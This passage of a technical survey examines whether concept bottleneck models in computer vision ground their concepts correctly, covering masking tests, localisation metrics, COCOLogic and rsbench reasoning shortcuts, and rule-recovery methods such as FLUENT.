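An appendix to Raman and colleagues' own paper gives a reason to let models use context when predicting concepts. They masked birds' tails with larger and larger patches and found that confident predictions of tail colour hardly changed. They suggest this may be because the tail is not visible in some CUB photographs, so a model can only predict its colour from something else, such as the chest. A birdwatcher would do the same, and a model that did not would be less accurate.

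Much of this disagreement is about what the score should mean. Inferring a hidden white tail from the chest is reasonable if the "white tail" score means that the bird probably has one, but it is an error if the score means that one is visible. On either reading, a clearly visible tail should affect the score more than the chest does. The irrelevant-masking result on CUB is therefore more worrying, because tail scores change about as much when the mask covers something else and leaves the tail visible as when it covers the tail. Replacing an attribute, as in SUB, is an even better test because the visible part then contradicts the context.

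### Do the important concepts exist, and where?

Masking shows whether a region affects a score. Aysel and colleagues instead compared explanations with known concepts and locations. They tested a post-hoc CBM with a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, using three metrics.

The concept global importance metric is the cosine similarity between the classifier's weights for a concept, one per species, and human labels that record which species have the concept. (Two variants use the average concept scores, alone or multiplied by the weights.) The similarities varied widely, and many were negative, including −0.63 for "black eye colour".

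The version based on weights is hard to interpret, because adding the same number to a concept's weight for every species changes all the species scores equally, so the predictions stay the same. For example, suppose the labels for three species are (1, 1, 0) and the weights are (−1, −1, −2). The similarity is −0.58. If we add 2 to each weight, they become (1, 1, 0) and the similarity rises to 1, but the model makes the same predictions. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a concept wrongly.

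The concept existence metric measures what share of the concepts that contribute most to the predicted species are present according to the labels. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight. The top concept was present in only 49% of test images, or 55% of those the model classified correctly. For the top five concepts, the figures were 41% and 46%. In one case, the list for an American redstart with a black throat began with "white throat" and also included "black throat".

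When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 84% of images. Most of the highest concept scores were therefore right, and the weights put the absent concepts on the list. Some of these may be listed correctly, because a negative score multiplied by a negative weight adds to the species score. For example, "white throat" could be on the redstart's list because the model correctly detected that the throat was not white. The explanation would then be misleading mainly because it doesn't show that the model scored the concept as absent.

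The concept location metric uses a heatmap for each concept. If $E_m(p)$ is the $m$-th of $d$ activations at position $p$, and $c_{jm}$ is the matching entry in the CAV for concept $j$, the map is

$$F_j(p) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} c_{jm}\,E_m(p).$$

A post-hoc CBM computes its concept score from activations averaged over all positions, so its CAVs cannot be spatially dependent, unlike some of those fitted on Elements. Because of this averaging, the map also divides the score exactly among the positions. Aysel and colleagues highlight the brightest part of the map and check whether it contains the centre of the relevant body part. They could do this for 89 of the 112 concepts.

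| Share of the image highlighted | Correct for the top concept | Correct for the top five | A randomly placed region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 31.8% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 53.9% | 50% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the body part is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. By that standard, the heatmaps were only slightly better than chance. The map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and a map for "blue crown" highlighted an area near the leg. Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks because the metrics do not directly measure whether an explanation is useful.

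### Training models to look in the right place

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to correct concept locations during training. Their model, LCBM, learns one prototype for each concept, which represents the concept's typical appearance in a small image patch. CLIP's scores for the patches guide the prototypes towards the right concepts. An extra training objective pushes each concept score to depend on the patches that resemble that concept's prototype.

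Each cell in the table below gives the results for a label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and LCBM, in that order. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the annotated box, divided by the total area they cover together. The last column gives the share of the concept score that remains after the box is blacked out.

| Images | Annotated point inside the heatmap | Overlap with the box | Score left after deletion |
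|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 65% / 54% / 72% | 28% / 23% / 30% | 87% / 90% / 79% |
| ImageNet animals | 57% / 55% / 82% | 26% / 24% / 29% | 94% / 99% / 88% |
| Skin conditions | 87% / 65% / 85% | 35% / 22% / 37% | 81% / 89% / 66% |

LCBM did best in most of these comparisons, but the heatmap results favour it because Jeon and colleagues drew the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, and LCBM's extra training objective acts on nearly the same quantity. On the animal pictures, the share of heatmaps containing the annotated point rose from 57% to 82%, while overlap improved by only two or three percentage points. Larger highlighted areas could produce both changes without being much more precise. The improvement on car photographs is more convincing, with overlap rising from 18% to 30%.

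The deletion test depends less on the training objective. LCBM kept 79% of its average concept score on CUB after the relevant part was covered with a black box, so its scores still lack much locality. Jeon and colleagues do not report the effect of covering an irrelevant part with a box of the same size, so some of LCBM's larger drop may be a general sensitivity to black boxes.

VLG-CBM's heatmaps located concepts less accurately than the label-free CBM's, which is surprising because VLG-CBM learns its concepts from a detector that draws boxes. However, VLG-CBM was better at identifying which concepts were present. On CUB, a language model given the images classified 68% of VLG-CBM's most influential concepts as present, compared with 45% for the label-free CBM.

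### Parts with attributes, and the object they belong to

A concept score can also respond to a part of the wrong object. For example, "streamlined head" could fit a fish or the person holding it. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) addresses this with an object-aware CBM that finds the main object first and ignores concept responses outside it. Other designs, such as the one in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), go further and encode concepts for individual objects before combining them.

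Liu and colleagues made two test sets by adding attributes to existing part outlines. PartAttrCUB covers 70 bird species and eight parts, and PartAttrImageNet covers 40 classes. A language model wrote the attributes, software merged near-duplicates, and people checked a random sample. The birds' attributes describe groups of similar species. One group of gulls has the head attribute "seasonal fine brown penciling", which a photograph taken in another season would not show. The outlines therefore indicate where a head is more reliably than whether the listed attribute is visible on it.

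In this test, a model outlines each concept, such as a head of a particular shape, with different amounts of help. The overlap scores below are for the version that combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model Llama 3. Each score is the harmonic mean of the overlap on classes seen in training and the overlap on new classes, so a model cannot score well by succeeding only on familiar classes.

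| Information given to the model | PartAttrImageNet | PartAttrCUB |
|---|---|---|
| Object outline and class | 51.4% | 33.9% |
| Object outline only | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 20.8% |

Removing the outline reduced performance only slightly, so the model can usually find the object without it. Removing the class reduced performance more. One likely reason is that the class narrows down which attributes to look for. If so, this is another way the model relies on context.

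The choice of backbone matters as much as the method. With neither kind of help, a version built on DINOv3 reached 29.3% on PartAttrCUB, compared with the 20.8% in the table. For PartAttrImageNet with full help, Liu and colleagues report that the best result, 57.8%, came from a version that combines DINO with a language model. But that version's overlaps, 74.0% on familiar classes and 39.7% on new ones, have a harmonic mean of 51.7%. If that is the correct figure, the DINOv3 version's 56.0% is the best result.

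The object-aware design has a much clearer advantage when the model has to find plain parts, such as "head" or "wing", without help. According to Liu and colleagues' conference slides, it scored 46.5% on PartAttrImageNet and 30.9% on PartAttrCUB, compared with 6.3% and 4.7% for the baseline.

### ConceptSMILE: masking many regions at once

Outlines of parts are rare outside a few datasets. In *ConceptSMILE* (July 2026), Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues tested two existing concept detectors by masking many combinations of regions. The detectors were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a VLM that answered a fixed prompt. The tests used 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

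The method divides each photograph into about seven regions and makes 50 copies with different regions blacked out. It records how far each concept score shifts, then fits a surrogate model that predicts the shift from which regions are blacked out, giving more weight to copies that are more similar to the original. The surrogate explained about 85% of the variation for MedSAM and 51% for the VLM. These figures measure how predictable the shifts are but don't show whether they come from the right regions.

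ConceptSMILE measures object grounding by correlating how strongly the masks affect a concept's evidence with how much the concept's score changes. Across two detectors, three concepts and four datasets, only seven of the 24 correlations were statistically significant. Each dataset had ten photographs, so the other 17 results may reflect a lack of data as much as a lack of grounding.

The VLM's "blood vessels" score accounts for four of the seven, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. But vessels run across most of the retina, so masks that hide more vessels usually hide more of the picture. A VLM that became less confident as the picture went dark could produce the same correlation. On one of these datasets, the regions that mattered most to the "blood vessels" score were usually not the ones marked as containing vessels, which is another reason to doubt that the score depends on the vessels.

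Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs to see whether the explanations changed. The VLM's explanations for lesions often stayed almost identical, even though its lesion scores showed no significant relationship with the masked evidence. An explanation can be stable because irrelevant marks don't affect the score, or because the score doesn't change much whatever the image shows.

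### What a correct heatmap proves

If the heatmap for "yellow belly" highlights the belly, the score depends on activations at that position. But in a deep network, those activations can depend on a large part of the image, so the head may still influence the score. Covering the head would test for this.

A correct location also doesn't show that the score responds to yellow. A detector for bellies of any colour would produce the same map, and only changing the belly's colour would distinguish it from a detector for yellow bellies.

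Even a score that passes both tests may have little effect on the species prediction. Suppose blacking out the belly lowers the "yellow belly" score from 0.9 to 0.2, and the concept's weight for goldfinch is 3. In a CBM with a linear classifier and no side path, this concept accounts for a drop of $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$ in the goldfinch score. If the goldfinch score falls by 5, the remaining 2.9 comes from other concepts. If the weight were zero, the heatmap would look the same, but the concept would contribute nothing to the prediction.

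Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts in CUB images and found that the species prediction can also depend on a region more than the concept score does. A heatmap of the concept score would not have shown how much the prediction depended on those parts.

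## COCOLogic and rsbench: classes defined by combinations of objects

Locality tests check concepts one at a time, but a class can also depend on how several objects combine. COCOLogic is a set of COCO photographs sorted into ten classes by logical rules about the objects in them. Even when the rules are known exactly, as they are here, a model can predict the correct class without finding the right objects. rsbench is a collection of tasks in which this can happen.

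### Ten rules for everyday photographs

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* introduced COCOLogic in 2025. The rules use COCO's own object labels, so nobody had to annotate the photographs again.

| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Leash vs Licence | A dog or a car, but not both | 4,188 |
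| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one kind of vehicle out of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
| Rural Animal Scene | A cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 |
| Personal Transport | A person, and a bicycle or a car but not both | 279 |
| Breakfast Guests | A bowl, and a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two kinds of animal out of cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Ambiguous Pairs | A cat or a dog but not both, and a bicycle or a motorcycle but not both | 36 |
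| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

The classes contain 24,493 images in total, 98% of them in the five largest classes. If the test images have the same proportions, a model could get every image in the five small classes wrong and lose only about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

Each image has to satisfy exactly one rule. A photograph of a cat watching a bird, with no other object from the table, satisfies the Pair of Pets rule because it contains exactly two of the three pets. It fails Leash vs Licence because it has neither a dog nor a car, and it also fails the other eight rules. The photograph therefore belongs to Pair of Pets. If it also showed an empty chair, it would satisfy the Empty Seat rule too and would be left out of the dataset.

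This exclusion changes what some classes contain. A picture of a person riding a bicycle is the obvious example of Personal Transport, but it is excluded because it shows exactly one kind of vehicle and so also satisfies Odd Ride Out. By the printed rules, a picture of a person with a bicycle can stay in Personal Transport only if it also shows a motorcycle or a bus. A model can therefore do well on the class by learning something other than the rule in the table.

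### Lost counts and lost pairings

A whole-image CBM gives each concept one score per image. A "pelican" score of 0.9 means the image probably shows a pelican, but it doesn't indicate whether there are one or two.

The score also does not record which attribute belongs to which object. Suppose one street scene has a red car and a blue bus, and another has a blue car and a red bus. The concepts "red", "blue", "car" and "bus" are present in both, so an accurate whole-image CBM gives both scenes the same four scores. No classifier can distinguish the two scenes using only these scores.

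The object-centric concept bottleneck (OCB) scores objects separately, in four steps:

1. A pretrained detector proposes boxes around objects. OCB discards boxes that are very small, very large or uncertain, and any box that largely overlaps a more certain one. It keeps at most $k$ boxes.
2. SpLiCE, a method that describes a CLIP embedding with a few words from a large vocabulary, scores the concepts in the whole image and in each cropped box.
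3. OCB aggregates these scores into one list.
4. A linear classifier predicts the class from the list. It is the only part that needs training.

Suppose "pelican" scores 0.5 for the whole image and 0.6 and 0.8 for two boxes. The aggregation methods treat these numbers differently:

| Aggregation | Result for "pelican" | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.8 | The number of pelicans |
| Sum | 1.9 | Whether there are a few strong scores or many weak ones |
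| Count of non-zero scores | 3 | The strength of each score |
| Sum and count | 1.9 and 3 | Which box each score came from |
| Concatenation | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | Nothing, but the list grows with every box |

The count is 3 for two pelicans because it includes the whole image.

Aggregation can also undo the separation of objects. If we take the maximum or the sum over the boxes, the two street scenes again get the same scores for "red", "blue", "car" and "bus". *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* acknowledges that aggregation can lose the link between concepts and objects, and that only concatenation preserves it.

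Even with concatenation, a linear classifier cannot make full use of the link. The red car may be in the first or second box, depending on which object the detector detects with higher confidence. The classifier's scores for the two orders of the red-car scene add up to the same total as its scores for the two orders of the blue-car scene, because each colour and each vehicle appears once in each position. The classifier therefore can't put both orders of one scene above a threshold and both orders of the other below it unless the vocabulary has a single concept for "red car".

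COCOLogic tests neither ability, because its rules depend only on which kinds of object are present, not on their number or colour.

### Class accuracy with and without objects

The OCB experiments compare Mask R-CNN, a detector trained to find COCO's object categories, with SAM, a general tool for outlining anything in an image. One of the two whole-image CBMs is allowed as many active concepts as OCB, so OCB cannot outperform it just by using more concepts. Results are accuracies for COCOLogic and SUN397 (scene photographs), and mean average precision for PASCAL-VOC and COCO, where an image can have several labels.

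| Model | PASCAL-VOC | COCO | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image CBM | 82.4 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Whole-image CBM, as many concepts as OCB | 82.9 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |

OCB did best everywhere, with its largest lead on COCOLogic. But most of that lead depends on a detector trained on the objects that define the classes. When SAM replaces the detector, OCB's lead over the CBM with the same number of concepts shrinks from 8.8 points to 2.4.

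The way of combining the boxes mattered about as much as having them. These are the COCOLogic accuracies with Mask R-CNN:

| Aggregation | 1 box | 3 boxes | 7 boxes | 10 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 67.8 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Maximum | 64.3 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| Concatenation | 65.3 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| Sum and count | 67.4 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Count | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.8 | 61.3 |

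The headline 68.8% is the best result of all the combinations tried, and the worst combinations do no better than the whole-image CBM with the same number of concepts. Counting did badly on COCOLogic but was the best choice on PASCAL-VOC, where sum and count reached 85.7 with seven boxes, compared with 83.3 for the maximum. The OCB paper attributes counting's poor result on COCOLogic to overfitting. Counting objects of the same kind also doesn't help a classifier apply COCOLogic's rules.

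A single box accounts for most of the improvement, although nearly all the rules involve more than one kind of object. Some of the gain may therefore come from a closer look at the most prominent object rather than from reasoning about several objects.

The evidence for OCB is almost entirely class accuracy. Its explanations appear only in two example pictures. In one, the boxes add a fork and a wine glass that the whole-image scores missed, and in the other, they reveal a second pelican. The experiments do not measure whether a box's concept scores are right, or whether hiding an object changes the scores attributed to it.

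### Near misses in COCOLogic-V2

Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *COCOLogic-V2*, point out two flaws in the original dataset, the uneven class sizes and the shortcuts. A bowl alone, they say, predicts Breakfast Guests. (The rules also allow bowls in other classes, such as Occupied Interior, so the bowl is presumably a strong clue and not a perfect one.)

The new version has 25,000 training and 3,500 test images, each labelled yes or no for ten separate rules. Some of the new rules require counting individual objects, such as "exactly three bowls or exactly three cups" and "as many people as surfboards". The main addition is a set of near misses, images that fail a rule but would satisfy it with one change. A picture with a bottle and a cup satisfies the rule "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza". A picture with only a bottle, or with all three, is a near miss, while a beach with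 none of them is an easy negative.

| Source of the concepts | Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Linear | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| True object labels | Small neural network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | Small neural network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| CLIP, whole image | Linear | 84.7% | 28.1% |
| OCB | Linear | 85.8% | 31.2% |
| OCB | Small neural network | 86.2% | 31.3% |
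| None (ordinary ResNet-50) | – | 86.8% | 40.5% |

OCB reached a balanced accuracy of 85.8% but wrongly accepted more than two thirds of the near misses, apparently because it had learned to accept any image containing the relevant objects. It beat whole-image CLIP by one point overall and three on near misses, a much smaller lead than on the original COCOLogic. Access to object counts gave it no substantial advantage on the counting rules, and Steinmann and colleagues attribute this to noisy concept scores.

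The rows with true labels help separate failures caused by the classifier from those caused by errors in the concepts. A linear classifier cannot compute "a dog or a car, but not both", because if each object alone pushes the score over the threshold, the two together push it further. It therefore fails on near misses even when every concept is correct, while a small neural network gets 94% of them right. With OCB's concepts, replacing the linear classifier with the neural network made almost no difference, so errors in the concepts were enough to cause the failure.

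The near-miss figures are rough, because they average over types of near miss and some types have only three test images. The near misses also don't detect every shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues note that a model could still use water to answer the question about people and surfboards.

In a smaller version of the dataset, models must work out a rule from 24 hand-picked images and then apply it to new ones. Their explanations can be compared with the true rule. Claude Opus 4.7 was 75.5% accurate and stated one rule exactly, "a traffic light with a bicycle, bus or train". Its description of the rule about bottles, cups and pizzas was related but imprecise. A system that searches for short logical programs reached 89% with the true object labels but 72% when it detected the objects with Gemma 4, so recognising the objects was a large part of the difficulty.

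### Right labels from wrong concepts

Suppose a model detects dogs and cars, and a fixed rule then labels the picture 1 if it shows one of them but not both. This is exclusive-or, the rule for Leash vs Licence. Now suppose that the model has both concepts backwards:

| In the picture | Model reports | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Dog and car | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | Car only | 1 | 1 |
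| Car only | Dog only | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and car | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts every label correctly but gets every concept wrong. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model satisfies the rule with concepts that do not match their names. It does not require leakage, since the rule uses only the concepts' yes-or-no values, and the explanation is still faithful to the model.

The fixed rule on Elements could expose wrong concepts because each class corresponded to a single combination of concepts. Under exclusive-or, two combinations share each label, so a model can swap them without changing the label.

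The error becomes visible when the rule changes. If the model uses the same concepts to decide whether a picture contains both a dog and a car, it is wrong on every picture that has both or neither.

### What rsbench measures

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks with known reasoning shortcuts. Some tasks apply arithmetic or logical formulas to handwritten digits, and others use coloured shapes or rendered 3D objects. In BDD-OIA, a model sees a photograph from a car's dashboard and has to decide which of four actions are safe, based on 21 concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian". Both of these concepts mean "stop", so a model can confuse them and still choose the right action. SDD-OIA replaces the photographs with rendered traffic scenes whose contents the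 experimenter can control.

rsbench scores the concepts as well as the labels. It also reports concept collapse, the share of concepts that a model never uses. A model that reads every handwritten digit as 0, 1, 2 or 3 uses four of the ten digits, so its collapse is 0.6.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five kinds of model, all from before 2025. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are neurosymbolic, meaning a neural network detects the concepts and predefined logical rules turn them into a label. Each cell below gives the F1 score for labels, then for concepts.

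| Model | Adding digits | Patterns of coloured shapes | Rendered traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| CBM | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

DeepProbLog added digits almost perfectly while misreading nearly all of them. The CBM scored best on concepts in every task, but it was the only model trained with some concept labels. The ordinary network and CLIP have no named concepts, so the researchers extracted concepts from them with TCAV. They warn that this extraction can add noise, which may partly explain the two models' low concept scores.

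They then changed the traffic rules to those for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. Every model's label score fell, by 0.09 for CLIP and by 0.46 for the ordinary network. The size of the drop did not correspond to the concept scores, which were nearly the same for these two models (0.43 and 0.44).

### Counting the shortcuts in a task

Besides testing whether a trained model took a shortcut, rsbench can check before any training whether a task allows one. Its program countrss translates the rule and the training examples into a logical formula and counts the ways of reading the concepts that give every example the right label. If there is more than one, the task has shortcuts.

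For exclusive-or with three yes-or-no concepts and all combinations in the training data, the count is 24. The label depends on whether the number of true concepts is odd, so it stays the same if the model flips no concepts or any two of them, which gives four options. The model can also put the three concepts in any of six orders, and 4 × 6 = 24. If the rule is "all three are true", any flip would change the label for some combinations, so only the six orders remain. With a single training example, the count for exclusive-or rises to 192.

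Missing examples cause shortcuts in arithmetic too. One rsbench task uses the digits 0 to 4 but shows only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of reading the digits fit all four:

| Written digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) counts the same two shortcuts with a different solver. Both disappear if no two digits can share a reading, or if someone labels just the digit 2. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, their solver took less than a second on each of eight rsbench tasks.

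For the driving tasks, they report at least 10,000 shortcuts, the limit at which the solver stopped counting. Their automatic repair for BDD-OIA had to fix all 21 concepts, which amounts to labelling everything, and it failed completely on SDD-OIA. For the tasks without handwritten digits, however, they used only two to eight invented examples. A real training set would rule out more shortcuts, so the true counts could be much lower.

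*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) raises a more basic objection to these counts. The method assumes that all concepts take values from one shared set. In the task with rendered 3D objects, colour, shape, material and size each have their own values, and a shape detector cannot output "red". The assumption behind the 5,759 shortcuts reported for that task therefore does not hold. It also fails for the coloured shapes and both driving tasks. The objection does not apply to the counts for handwritten digits, but they still depend on the set-up. For a task that pairs even digits with even and odd with odd, Takemura and colleagues find 35 shortcuts and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gives 49.

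A CBM that also learns its classifier has even more freedom, because a negative weight can compensate for a "dog" score that means "no dog". Takemura and colleagues report that the rsbench group later studied such cases as joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts and the learned rule are both wrong.

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts is the only general way to rule out shortcuts. A more modest aim is a model that shows uncertainty when several readings of the picture fit the label. Most neurosymbolic models cannot do this because they predict each concept independently. Suppose an exclusive-or label is 1, so the picture shows either only a dog or only a car. A model that gives each concept a 50% chance also gives a 25% chance to "both" and 25% to "neither", which contradict the label. To fit the label, it has to put all the probability on one reading.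 *Moose* (2026) describes two remedies. BEARS trains several concept detectors that learn different shortcuts, so their disagreement reveals the ambiguity. NeSyDM predicts the concepts jointly.

### FLUENT: which rule does the image satisfy?

A class label is weak evidence about concepts partly because many combinations of them lead to the same label. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) requires its method, FLUENT, to identify which of several expert rules an image satisfies, as well as its class.

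Their synthetic images contain up to 16 kinds of invented object, with names such as Alorn and Krad, at random positions on a tiled background. Each of the three classes has two rules, and an image belongs to a class if it satisfies either one. One rule for the class Kallow requires an Alorn or a Vornex, plus a Frib or a Voop, and forbids four other objects. The other requires a Krad or a Zandool, both of which the first rule forbids. Every image satisfies exactly one of the six rules.

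FLUENT trains a classifier for the classes and a detector for each object, both on top of a pretrained network. It then measures how often each one errs and uses the error rates to weigh the evidence for each rule. Suppose half the images contain a Krad, and its detector fires on 90% of those and on 20% of the rest. If the detector fires, the support for "Krad" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "no Krad". A rule's total support combines these support values for all the objects it mentions with the evidence from the predicted class.

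Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 pretrained networks on 300 images. These are four of the results:

| Network | Correct class | Average concept accuracy | Correct rule | Class implied by the rule is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Swin-B | 99.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 99.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% |

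The best network recovered the right rule for 290 of the 300 images. A version of ConvNeXt V2-L without fine-tuning had a concept accuracy of 56.9% and recovered the right rule for only 54.0% of the images, although its classifier was more than 94% accurate. Since each class has two rules, someone who knew the class and guessed the rule would be right about half the time, so this network's concepts contributed very little.

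The ResNet-50 row shows that the chosen rule does not explain the classifier. The rule implied the right class for 85.3% of the images and the classifier predicted it for 39.0%, so they disagreed on at least 46%. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. The rule describes what separately trained detectors found in the image, so recovering it is evidence of concept correctness but not of model faithfulness.

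The experiment used one training run per setting and did not check whether the classes could be predicted from the backgrounds. A second test, on photographs of bees, is weaker because its concept labels are the same for every bee in a group, whatever the photograph shows, and because all 600 test images were also used to estimate the classifier's error rates. Even so, the class implied by the rule was less accurate than the classifier's own prediction for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 points.

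Wrong concepts can also lead to the right rule. The Kallow rule accepts an Alorn or a Vornex, so a detector that mistakes one for the other can still lead to that rule, just as a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light still stops.
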